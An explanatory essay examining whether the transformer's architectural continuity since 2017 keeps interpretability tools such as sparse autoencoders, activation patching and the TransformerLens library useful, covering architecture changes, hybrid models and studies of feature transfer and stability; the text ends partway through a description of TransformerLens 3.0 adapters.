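# Transformer continuity since 2017 and the durability of AI research tools

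## The claim that AI is a stationary research target

A transformer is a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017, in a paper on machine translation titled "Attention Is All You Need". Nearly every leading language model since then, including the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, has been some form of transformer. People who study these models rely on research infrastructure, which is the software, trained components, datasets and services that many projects share. This infrastructure costs money to build, and a large enough change in the models can make it useless.

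One argument for funding AI research tools is that the transformer has kept the same basic design for nine years. On this view, AI is a fairly stationary target, meaning it changes slowly enough for tools built to study it to stay useful. The clearest test cases come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally when it produces an output, because its tools examine the model's internals most closely.

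### What happens inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the numbers it learns during training. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and a given input, so they differ with every prompt. A checkpoint is one set of trained weights. If a company trains its model a little further, it gets a new checkpoint with the same architecture, and much of the trouble with the argument comes from that fact.

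The model turns each token into a vector, x, and passes the vectors through a stack of transformer blocks. DeepSeek V3, an open model from December 2024, has 61 of them, according to the comparison of open models by Raschka (2025). Each block makes two updates:

$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$$

$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{FeedForward}(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$$

Norm rescales the vector to keep its numbers in a workable range. (The 2017 design had this step after each layer; GPT-2 popularised putting it before, as here.)

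Attention moves information between tokens. The layer computes three vectors for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. How well the query of token t matches the key of token s decides how much of the value of s flows to t:

$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \mathrm{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\,v_s$$

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. In softmax attention, the weights a are positive and sum to one, so each token receives a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it. A layer runs several such "heads" in parallel and adds up their results. The feed-forward layer then takes each token's vector separately, widens it, applies a nonlinear function and narrows it again. After the last block, a final layer converts each vector into a score for every possible next token.

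For a toolmaker the important symbols are the two plus signs. No layer overwrites x. Each layer adds to it, so after block ℓ the vector equals the original token vector plus everything that the attention and feed-forward layers have added so far:

$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{attn}_k + \mathrm{ff}_k\right)$$

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives the stream's additive structure as one of the main reasons transformers suit this research, since it lets a researcher split a computation into the contributions of individual layers.

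A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. To address this, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of those directions match something a person can name.

Activation patching tests whether a value inside a model affects its output. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, using sentences that name three friends and say that two of them give a necklace to someone, leaving the model to supply the third name. When they copied in activations from a version with a different name, the answer shifted most at the first layer and at layer 39 of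 48, so they knew where to look for the mechanism.

### The argument in four steps

1. Leading language models have shared one architecture since 2017.
2. Research tools depend on that architecture.
3. So tools built now will keep working.
4. So shared tools repay the investment in them.

Steps 1 and 2 do not establish step 3, for two reasons. First, nine years of continuity is evidence that the architecture will last a tenth, but does not guarantee it. Second, step 2, as worded, implies that a tool may break if the architecture changes, while step 3 requires the converse, that a tool keeps working as long as the architecture stays the same. The converse holds only if the tool depends on nothing else that changes. An SAE does not meet this condition, because it learns its directions from the activations of one checkpoint, and further training can change those activations while every formula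 above stays the same.

Under step 2, the more tightly a tool depends on the architecture, the more the whole argument depends on the transformer lasting. A tool that did not depend on the architecture at all would survive a change of architecture, so the argument would not need step 1.

Stationarity matters because it determines whether work accumulates. A biologist who determines a protein's structure or sequences a genome records something that will be the same next year, so later researchers can build on it. A single checkpoint is at least as stable. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that a researcher who misses a recording can return to exactly the same artificial neurons and find them unchanged, which is impossible with a brain. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he sees the core of his field as taking a single checkpoint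 and understanding it. But developers keep releasing new checkpoints, and people mostly want to know about the current ones. Findings about GPT-2 remain true of GPT-2, but how much of the tooling and knowledge carries over to the next model is an open question. The shared architecture is supposed to make that transfer possible.

### Who actually holds this view

The argument has no standard version. It combines claims that different people hold separately, and some of them would probably reject the conclusion.

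Stack Overflow's *LLMs evolve quickly. Their underlying architecture, not so much* (2024) comes closest to making this claim in print. It observes that new models appear constantly while their underlying design has stayed close to that of the original GPT, and it recommends learning that design in depth. But this advice is about knowledge, which stays useful longer than software does. An engineer who understands attention can quickly pick up a variant of it, while a program that expects one layout of layers may crash on another.

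There is good evidence for step 1. Raschka compared GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 and noted how structurally similar they still are. Skarupke (2026), in *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better*, reports that the source code of a modern open model looks very much like the 2017 design, a stack of attention blocks, matrix multiplications and normalisation layers, but that almost everything has changed in the details. Both points are correct, and which one matters for a given tool depends on the parts of the model it works with.

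Barez and colleagues make most of the argument in step 2. They say that the field mainly studies transformers because they are the dominant architecture, and that researchers developed many of its defining techniques specifically for residual streams, feed-forward layers and attention. They list whether the field's tools and findings are specific to transformers as an open problem, and do not conclude that the techniques will remain useful.

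Step 4 has support from a real funder, but for reasons that have little to do with steps 1 to 3. TransformerLens is an open-source library, created by Nanda, for loading language models and reading or editing their activations. In 2025 its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, asked for money on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects directly. He requested $10,000 for two months of his own work, $3,000 for a junior contributor, and $30,000 in all to support the library through the rest of the year. Nanda, who paid for the two months, wrote that open research tooling speeds up the work of people outside large organisations and that the library is popular. He had also often heard complaints about the problem Meyer wanted to solve, which was that each new model or architecture had to be reimplemented and checked before the library could support it. So in the best-documented case of someone funding a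 shared tool of this kind, the funder paid because the research target keeps changing.

Explicit denials of the argument are about as scarce as statements of it. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) reviews the doubts he regularly hears about his field, such as that networks are beyond understanding, that analysis is overrated, or that it has not improved models or made them safer. None of these doubts is that the architecture will change and make the tools obsolete. Durability comes up only through the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computation end up beating systems that people design around human knowledge. One researcher's list is weak evidence about a whole field, but it suggests that architectural change is not the standard complaint. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso are an exception, since they open their paper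 by asking whether interpretability techniques will generalise to new architectures, and then try some on one.

### Where the objections land

One objection to step 1 is that whether models share "one architecture" depends on how closely one looks. Developers have replaced many of the parts inside the block. Some have also replaced softmax attention, in some or all layers, with a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that the model updates at every token. The residual stream makes such swaps easy, because a new kind of layer only has to read a vector and add a vector. For the same reason, whether a hybrid model is still a transformer may have no clear yes or no answer. Someone defending step 1 can always save it by using the word more loosely, but a tool that needs attention weights would still have none to read in the replaced layers.

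Step 2 takes fire from opposite directions. Perhaps tools depend on less than the full architecture. The model that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied, a 370-million-parameter version of Mamba, has no attention layers at all, yet they could patch the connection from layer i to layer j with simple arithmetic:

$$\mathrm{input}_j - \mathrm{output}_i + \mathrm{output}_i^{\mathrm{corrupted}}$$

Here the last term comes from the run on the altered prompt. This works because Mamba's layers also add their outputs to a residual stream. The paper describes its results as initial evidence that such tools work well on Mamba, which seems about right for a study of one small model and one task. The experiments also relied on a separate library, MambaLens, so someone had to adapt the tools to Mamba first. If similar results hold on larger models, step 3 could remain true even after transformers are replaced,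 and the argument's conclusion would be true but one of its premises would be unnecessary.

The more damaging possibility is that tools depend on more than the architecture. Nearly everyone still counts mixture-of-experts models as transformers. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. Barez and colleagues point out that patching a value in such a model can change which experts the later layers select, making it hard to separate the effect of the patched value from the effect of the rerouting. The software still runs and returns a number, but one that is harder to interpret.

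Reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out long intermediate steps before it answers, raises a similar difficulty without changing the block. So do agents, in which software around the model supplies tools, memory and instructions. Most current methods for tracing a mechanism explain how the model produced one particular token, according to the same survey, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to explain with them. "Keep working" in step 3 can therefore mean that a tool still runs or that it still answers the questions people have, and a tool can run without errors for years while answering a shrinking share of those questions.

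The objections to step 4 are about money and use. Somebody has to maintain the tool. Meyer addressed this for TransformerLens by wrapping existing models instead of rewriting each one, and he reported on Manifund that the test release of version 3 had "hypothetical support" for almost 5,000 models, compared with 200 for version 2. Upkeep can therefore fall even if models keep changing as much as before. A tool's lifespan also doesn't determine its value. Barez and colleagues want investors to compare the safety gained from large interpretability projects with what the same resources would achieve elsewhere. A long-lasting tool may never justify its cost if it is expensive and has few users, while a cheap, widely used one can do so before it becomes outdated.

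### A different dispute about transformers

None of this requires a view on the more public dispute over whether transformers will lead to human-level AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, believes that scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI, and his startup AMI Labs is working on systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that an age of scaling has given way to a new age of research. Both remarks appear in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the news outlet Transformer.

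A funder could agree with LeCun completely and still pay for transformer tools, as long as the tools earn back their cost before his alternative displaces the transformer. Conversely, transformers might reach general intelligence even as changes in routing, training and surrounding software make today's tools obsolete.

The two questions do overlap for a funder who values a tool only for what it will reveal about the first systems capable of great harm. If those systems are not transformers, ten years of useful research on transformers may not be enough, and this funder has to ask how much of the work would carry over to them.

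## Which parts of the transformer have lasted since 2017

Since 2017, developers have replaced nearly every component inside the transformer block but kept the way the blocks fit together. The evidence for this is much better for models with public weights than for the strongest models.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a useful comparison with the original transformer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first among open-weight models in October 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. It has about 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) gives Kimi K3's dimensions.

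| Part | Transformer, 2017 | Open-weight models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Encoder of 6 layers and decoder of 6 | Usually one decoder stack; 93 layers in Kimi K3 |
| Length of each token's vector | 512 | 7,168 in Kimi K3 |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm, after each layer | Usually RMSNorm, before each layer |
| Position signal | Fixed waves added to the token vectors | Usually a rotation of queries and keys |
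| Feed-forward layer | Two matrices with a ReLU between them | Usually gated, with three matrices; a router chooses among many such networks in Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Keys and values | A separate set for every head | Shared between heads, or compressed as in Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Mixing across tokens | Softmax attention in every layer | Softmax attention in many models; a mix of softmax and linear attention in Kimi K3.1 Pro |
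| Residual connection | Plain addition | Plain addition in most models; a weighted mix of earlier blocks in Kimi K3 |

### What each change does

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), an encoder processed the whole source sentence, where each token could attend to tokens on both sides. A decoder then generated the translation one token at a time, with an extra attention layer that let it use the encoder's output. GPT-style models dropped the encoder and the extra layer, so the prompt and the answer became one sequence. This made training simpler, because the model can train on any text by predicting each token in it.

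The encoder has partly come back. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer network with 20 encoder layers and 20 decoder layers. Its encoder is causal, so each token attends only to the tokens before it, whereas tokens in the 2017 encoder could attend in both directions.

Moving the normalisation step looks like a small change, but it matters a great deal to toolmakers. If F is either an attention or a feed-forward layer, the two versions are:

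$$\text{2017:}\quad x \leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}(x + F(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{since GPT-2:}\quad x \leftarrow x + F(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$$

In the 2017 transformer, each layer rescales the entire running vector, including earlier layers' contributions, so the vector is not a plain sum of layer outputs. Developers later moved the normalisation to each layer's input, before the addition, because deep stacks train more stably when gradients have a clear path back to the first layer. This change produced the additive residual stream that interpretability researchers rely on.

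Most developers also switched from LayerNorm to RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} x_i^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

Here n is the length of the vector, γ is a learned scale for each entry, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm needs less computation and works about as well.

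Position signals exist because the attention formula ignores word order. If someone shuffled the earlier tokens, the weighted average would come out the same. The 2017 design fixed this by adding a pattern of sine and cosine waves to each token's vector. Rotary positions leave the vector alone and instead rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. If R_t is the rotation for position t, then:

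$$(R_t\,q_t)\cdot(R_s\,k_s) = q_t \cdot (R_{s-t}\,k_s)$$

The positional part of the score now depends only on the distance between the two tokens, so a head can learn "look one word back" once and apply it anywhere. This idea has spread to many open models. According to *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025), a function for rotary positions appears in more than 70 model files in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which holds reference code for most open models.

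The feed-forward layer gained a third matrix:

$$\text{2017:}\quad W_2\max(0,\,W_1x) \qquad\qquad \text{gated:}\quad W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

The maximum in the first formula is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and σ is usually a smoother function. In the gated form, one projection of the vector controls how much of another gets through. The case for the gated form is mostly empirical. Developers adopted it because models trained with it scored better for the same computation.

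Developers changed keys and values to save memory. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, and the cache grows with every token:

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head length} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

OLMo 2 7B has 32 layers and keeps separate keys and values for each of its 32 heads, so it needs 512 KiB per token to store them. Llama 3 8B also has 32 layers but needs only 128 KiB per token, because each group of four query heads shares one set of keys and values. *Sebastian Raschka’s LLM Architecture Gallery*, a summary of Raschka's collection of model diagrams, gives both figures. For a text of about a million tokens, OLMo 2 7B would need 512 GiB and Llama 3 8B would need 128 GiB.

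Latent attention, which Kimi K3.1 Pro uses, saves memory differently, by storing a compressed vector from which the model can recover keys and values. DeepSeek-V4 also compresses along the text, combining several positions into one stored entry, as *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) explains. In the smaller Flash version, 20 of the 41 global attention layers read a cache compressed 128 to 1, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). An attention weight in one of those layers applies to a stretch of text, so it is harder to tell which word the model was using.

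The 2017 form of attention has become rare. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* sorts 138 model diagrams by attention type. Classic multi-head attention is the main mechanism in only four, one of which is GPT-2. Some form of shared keys and values appears in 96, and latent attention in 36.

### What has stayed the same

Despite these changes, a language model is still a stack of residual blocks that alternate between mixing information across tokens and processing each token separately. Developers still train it by gradient descent to predict tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a newer optimiser and extra modules that predict more than one token ahead, but these are variations on the same method.

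The residual connection is the least secure item on this list. Kimi K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks and keeps a summary vector for each completed block. Before every attention or feed-forward layer, the model compares these summaries, the original token vector and the progress of the current block, and combines them:

$$h = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_i$$

Each s is one of at most nine such vectors, and the weights α vary by layer and by token. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), which proposes an alternative, describes the ordinary residual stream as "lost at reset" in this design, because the running sum starts again at each block boundary. A researcher could still trace how much each earlier layer contributed, but would have to record the weights at every step. DeepSeek-V4 changes the residual stream differently, carrying several parallel copies of the running vector and mixing them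 with learned weights.

The plain additive residual stream dates from about 2019, and two of the best-known open-weight developers had moved away from it by 2026. That move should worry toolmakers more than the replacement of ReLU, because many tools read the stream and few depend on the activation function.

### Two definitions of "transformer"

Strictly defined, a transformer has softmax attention in every block. GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3 meet this definition, but Kimi K3.1 Pro does not because some of its layers use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size recurrent state. Therefore, by October 2026 at the latest, the leading open-weight models were no longer all transformers in this strict sense.

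In Raschka's collection, 23 models pair attention with linear-attention layers broadly like Kimi's, and another nine have Mamba-style or similar recurrent layers, for a total of 32 out of 138, or 23 percent. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one of the newest of these hybrids, which has three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, calls the present a hybrid era.

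Even the strict definition has unclear cases. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which ranked close behind Kimi among open-weight models in October, still uses softmax attention, but applies it only to a selection of compressed entries. If the definition requires softmax attention to cover every earlier token individually, this model doesn't meet it either.

A broad definition of the transformer includes any residual stack of token-mixing and per-token layers. Kimi K3.1 Pro easily meets this definition, under which the transformer has lasted without a break for the nine years since 2017. The broad definition is also closer to how developers use the term. For example, DeepSeek-V4's report says the model retains the transformer architecture, then lists changes to its attention and residual connections.

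The broad definition is so loose that almost every model meets it, including xLSTM 7B, the only one in Raschka's collection with no self-attention. Mamba arguably meets it too, although its block merges the two kinds of layer into one. Researchers developed both as alternatives to the transformer, so continuity under this definition reveals little about any particular tool.

### Measuring the continuity

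*Challenging Quadratic Attention* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025), a survey of alternatives to standard attention, provides one of the more direct checks. It counts hybrids as alternatives, so it tests something close to the strict definition. For models above 100 billion parameters, it relies on Chatbot Arena, a set of leaderboards where people vote between anonymous answers. In 2025 it found no model in the top ten that was "known to be built on an alternative architecture". One hybrid, MiniMax-Text-01, reached the top twenty on the text board.

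The result depends on model size. Among models of roughly one billion parameters, the alternatives Samba and RWKV-7 beat Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 on several tests. Between 14 and 70 billion parameters, the comparison included only two alternatives, both hybrids, and only one was competitive. The gap at the top has since narrowed. When Fichtl and colleagues updated their check in May 2026, hybrids ranked in the top five for web development and the top twenty for text.

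The original finding covers only known hybrids, so it doesn't rule out undisclosed hybrids among closed models. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists only closed models from Google, Meta and Anthropic in the text board's top ten for the last week of November 2026. Kimi K3 was 22nd and Kimi K3.1 Pro 27th. Repeating the top-ten test that week would have found no known hybrid in the text board's top ten, even if some of those models were hybrids.

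A second measure seems to show less continuity. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) reports that the company's library supported 40 model architectures at version 4, in November 2020, and more than 400 at version 5, in December 2025, with one to three models added every week for five years. Taken at face value, this tenfold increase in variety is hard to reconcile with a stable architecture.

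But the library counts a model as new even when most of its code is old. Hugging Face gives the example of GLM, a Chinese language model that uses the feed-forward layer from Microsoft's Phi-3 unchanged. Its attention layer is Llama's with a different final projection, and the class that assembles the model is also Llama's. In Hugging Face's map of which models borrow from which, Llama is the hub for text models, while Mamba is in a separate cluster.

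The amount of new code follows a similar pattern. Before the library let contributors define a model by its differences from existing ones, its model files grew by about 362 lines a day. Counting only the differences, the figure is about 25. This suggests that roughly nine-tenths of the code for a typical new model repeats existing code, although Hugging Face warns that lines of code do not measure complexity directly.

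Small differences in code can also cause large differences in behaviour. In the library, a model's settings file can specify the type of each layer, such as "full_attention" or "linear_attention", and changing that entry can remove the attention weights that a tool needs. So the count of 400 overstates variety, and the line count probably understates it. A better measure would sort models by the internal parts they share and weight them by how much people use or study them. Raschka's table sorts open models by shared parts, but it covers only the models he chose to draw and gives an obscure release the same weight as a popular one.

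The number of checkpoints has grown much faster than either measure. Hugging Face counted about 1,000 compatible checkpoints at version 4 and more than 750,000 at version 5, a 750-fold rise, while the number of architectures rose tenfold. For tools that researchers must retrain for each checkpoint, such as sparse autoencoders, the growth in checkpoints is more discouraging than the growth in architectures.

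### What closed laboratories disclose

All the detailed evidence above comes from open-weight models, which are not the strongest. On Artificial Analysis's October index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their best models only through their own services, as news.at notes, so outsiders cannot inspect the layers.

Published documents reveal very little about the architecture of proprietary models. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI called the model "Transformer-style" but withheld its size and architecture, citing competition and safety. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gave slightly more detail, describing a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer. Neither description settles whether every layer uses softmax attention, because developers also apply the word "transformer" to models whose internals have changed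 a good deal. Raschka (2026), in *My Workflow for Understanding LLM Architectures*, finds that technical reports have become less detailed even for open-weight models, though for those he can check the released files instead.

The evidence about closed models is indirect. Most of those at the top of the November text ranking accept a million tokens of context. With 2017-style keys and values, even a model the size of OLMo 2 7B would need half a terabyte of cache for one conversation of that length. Closed laboratories have therefore almost certainly changed how their models store or read earlier tokens. They could have compressed the cache and kept softmax attention in every layer, or replaced some of the attention layers, but it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

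## What research tools are tied to, and how long each tie lasts

A research tool can depend on a single checkpoint, the layout of a model's code, a kind of computation, or ideas about neural networks in general. These change at very different speeds.

| What the tool depends on | Examples | What breaks the tool | How long the tie has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | SAEs, probes, steering vectors | More training, or a switch to another model | Weeks or months, for someone who studies whichever model is currently best |
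| Code layout | Libraries that read and edit activations | New names or a new arrangement of the model's parts | About four years for the first design of TransformerLens |
| A kind of computation | The logit lens, attention maps | A layer that computes something else | Since 2020 for the logit lens |
| Neural networks in general | Features, circuits, probing | Nothing so far | Decades, for some ideas |

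A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as its language, from a model's activations. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

Most tools depend on several of these things at once. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, has a page for an SAE with 24,576 features that Joseph Bloom trained on GPT-2 small. The site files it under "blocks.3.hook_resid_pre", which is the TransformerLens library's name for a hook on the residual stream at the entrance to block 3. A hook is a piece of code that reads or changes a model's internal values while the model runs. So the SAE depends on GPT-2's weights, its label depends on TransformerLens's naming convention, and the method assumes that concepts correspond to directions in a vector space. GPT-2's weights have not changed since 2019, but TransformerLens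 changed its naming convention in 2026.

### Trained components and the checkpoint

An SAE learns directions in one model's residual stream, and nothing in the architecture determines which direction represents which concept. To see why, take any rotation matrix Q. Apply it to everything that the layers write to the stream, and undo it wherever a layer reads from the stream:

$$x' = Qx, \qquad W'_{\text{write}} = Q\,W_{\text{write}}, \qquad W'_{\text{read}} = W_{\text{read}}\,Q^{\top}$$

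Each layer still receives what it received before, because

$$W'_{\text{read}}\,x' = W_{\text{read}}\,Q^{\top}Q\,x = W_{\text{read}}\,x$$

A transformer's residual stream can be rotated if the model's weights are adjusted to compensate. RMSNorm doesn't interfere if its learned scales are first merged into the matrices that follow it, because rotation doesn't change a vector's length. The rotated model has the same architecture and gives the same answers, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the original would be useless on it because every direction has moved. There is also no reason to expect matching directions in two models that start training from different random weights.

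Further training of an existing model is a milder change, because it starts from weights that already have their directions in place. The usual example is training a base model, which only predicts text, to follow instructions as a chat model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained SAEs on both versions of several models. They then replaced one version's activations at a middle layer with their reconstruction from the other version's SAE, and measured how much this worsened next-token prediction.

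For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, an SAE trained on the base model worked almost as well on the chat model as one trained on the chat model itself. This failed for Gemma 1 2B, apparently because the chat model's weights had moved unusually far from the base model's. The SAEs also failed on activations with very large norms, which occurred mostly at special tokens such as the start-of-text token. These were less than 1 percent of activations, but they caused errors that spread through later layers, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

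Kissane and colleagues fixed this problem in the Mistral SAE by training it further on 5 million tokens from the chat model. Training a comparable SAE from scratch had taken 800 million tokens, 160 times as many. They measured reconstruction and sparsity, but not whether the repaired features were as easy to interpret, which is what most users of an SAE care about.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the test on six pairs of models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. They measured the share of the activations' variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct:

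- Giving the base model chat conversations instead of ordinary text raised this share by about 5 percent.
- Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 percent.
- Compared with SAEs trained on the chat models, the transferred SAEs did about 9 percent worse.

So most of the loss came from the new kind of text, and less from the new weights. The Qwen models lost very little from either, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. The comparison with chat SAEs probably makes the transferred ones look better than they are, because the chat SAEs were trained on only a quarter as much data.

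Galichin and colleagues also explain why good reconstruction can mislead. They gave both versions of each model identical text and picked out the tokens where the two activation vectors differed most, which were 13 to 17 percent of the total depending on the layer. At these tokens, the base SAE still reconstructed the chat model's vectors fairly well, but only 10 to 50 percent of the features active in either model were active in both. They call this feature drift, meaning that the chat model mostly reuses the base model's directions but in different circumstances. An SAE's weights can therefore carry over to a further-trained model even when much of what researchers wrote down about its features does not. For example, a note that a feature "activates on legal text" may need checking again.

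Both studies concern a model and its own descendant. For models with separate training histories, the rotation problem returns in full. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, got around it by fitting an affine map between the residual streams of two models:

$$x_B \approx A\,x_A + b$$

If A is the matrix that maps one model's activations to another's, and d is a feature's direction in the first model, then Ad is a first guess at its direction in the second. Researchers have used such maps to transfer SAE weights between models of different sizes, and they propose training SAEs on a small model and moving them to a larger one to save computation. They still have to fit a new map for each pair of models. Each crosscoder is also tied to one pair. It learns a single dictionary for a base model and its fine-tuned version,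 so a researcher can see which concepts changed between them. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses crosscoders to study chat training.

### SAEs that disagree about the same model

Even if the checkpoint never changes, training a second SAE on it gives a different set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their starting weights. They paired the features of the two SAEs and counted a feature as shared if it pointed in a similar direction to its partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

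By this test, only 42 percent of features matched between SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30 percent on Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had about 131,000 features. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the others. Many of the unmatched features had good explanations, so a researcher who trains one SAE will probably miss interpretable features that another run would have found.

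Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more encouraging picture. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated how often each feature came back:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of the other 95 SAEs that contain a match for feature } i}{95}$$

The average was about 0.75. Around 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent.

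The unstable features mattered little. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the SAE's reconstruction, removing stable ones hurt the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because the unstable ones are active less often. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation. As a group, they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, but each run divided that region into different features. After 10 billion tokens of training, about 8 percent of features were still unstable.

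This does not show that newer SAEs have solved the problem. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the dictionary grows, and their Llama dictionary was eight times larger than the one in the GPT-2 study. They also used the outputs of feed-forward layers instead of the residual stream, and required the encoders to match as well. Both groups found that the type of SAE matters. In the GPT-2 experiments, the older ReLU type had almost no unstable features but explained only 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for the TopK type at similar sparsity.

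Agreement between runs also has limits as evidence. It does rule out some illusions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although automatic explanations of the features could still score well. But in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) caution that a feature's recurrence does not show that researchers have understood its meaning.

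How a team retrains an SAE affects how long its labels remain useful. Suppose a team spends months labelling an SAE's features, then trains a new SAE from scratch for the next checkpoint. Many labels would have no matching feature in the new SAE, even if the model had barely changed. Starting from the old SAE, as Kissane and colleagues did with Mistral, should avoid much of this, since every feature starts out unchanged. This may be the better option even for a team that could afford to train from scratch.

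### Seven weeks at the top

How often a team has to do this depends on which models it wants to study. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports on a capabilities index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year, while the longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

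A team that took two months to train and label an SAE for the leading model would therefore usually finish after another model had overtaken it. But an SAE can stay useful for longer than seven weeks, because companies keep selling models after they lose the lead, and people still do useful research on GPT-2. A new leader can also be a further-trained version of an older model, in which case a small repair to the existing SAE might be enough.

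Outsiders cannot train an SAE on a closed model, however long it stays in the lead, so the seven-week figure matters most to the companies that build closed models. These companies also have the strongest reason to understand their newest model. A company that wants SAEs for every release will have to make training them a routine part of releasing a model.

### TransformerLens and the layout of code

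Software that reads activations doesn't depend on particular weights, so it usually works right away on a new checkpoint of a supported model. It does depend on how programmers arranged and named the model's parts, which can change even if the mathematics stays the same.

After leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, Nanda wrote TransformerLens because he was frustrated with the open-source tools for independent research, as he explains in the project description. There were good libraries for using and training models but very few for examining their internals. He based much of the design on Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool.

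Early versions of TransformerLens contained a single transformer program, HookedTransformer. To support a new model, a contributor loaded its weights into this program and reimplemented whatever the model did differently. Every model therefore had the same parts with the same names, so an experiment written for GPT-2 could run on Llama after a one-line change. But the library ran a copy of each model, and any difference between the copy and the original could be a bug. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) calls adding new models the biggest single problem with the first two versions. The library didn't keep up with new models, and requests for missing ones piled up.

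Version 3.0, from April 2026, reverses the arrangement. It runs the original code from Hugging Face's library and wraps it in a common interface called TransformerBridge. Each architecture needs an adapter, a short program that supplies three things:

- settings, such as the type of normalisation and whether the model uses rotary positions;
- a map from the common names to the model's own names, for example from "q" to "q_proj" for the query matrix;
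- rules for reshaping the weights into the layout that the library's users expect.

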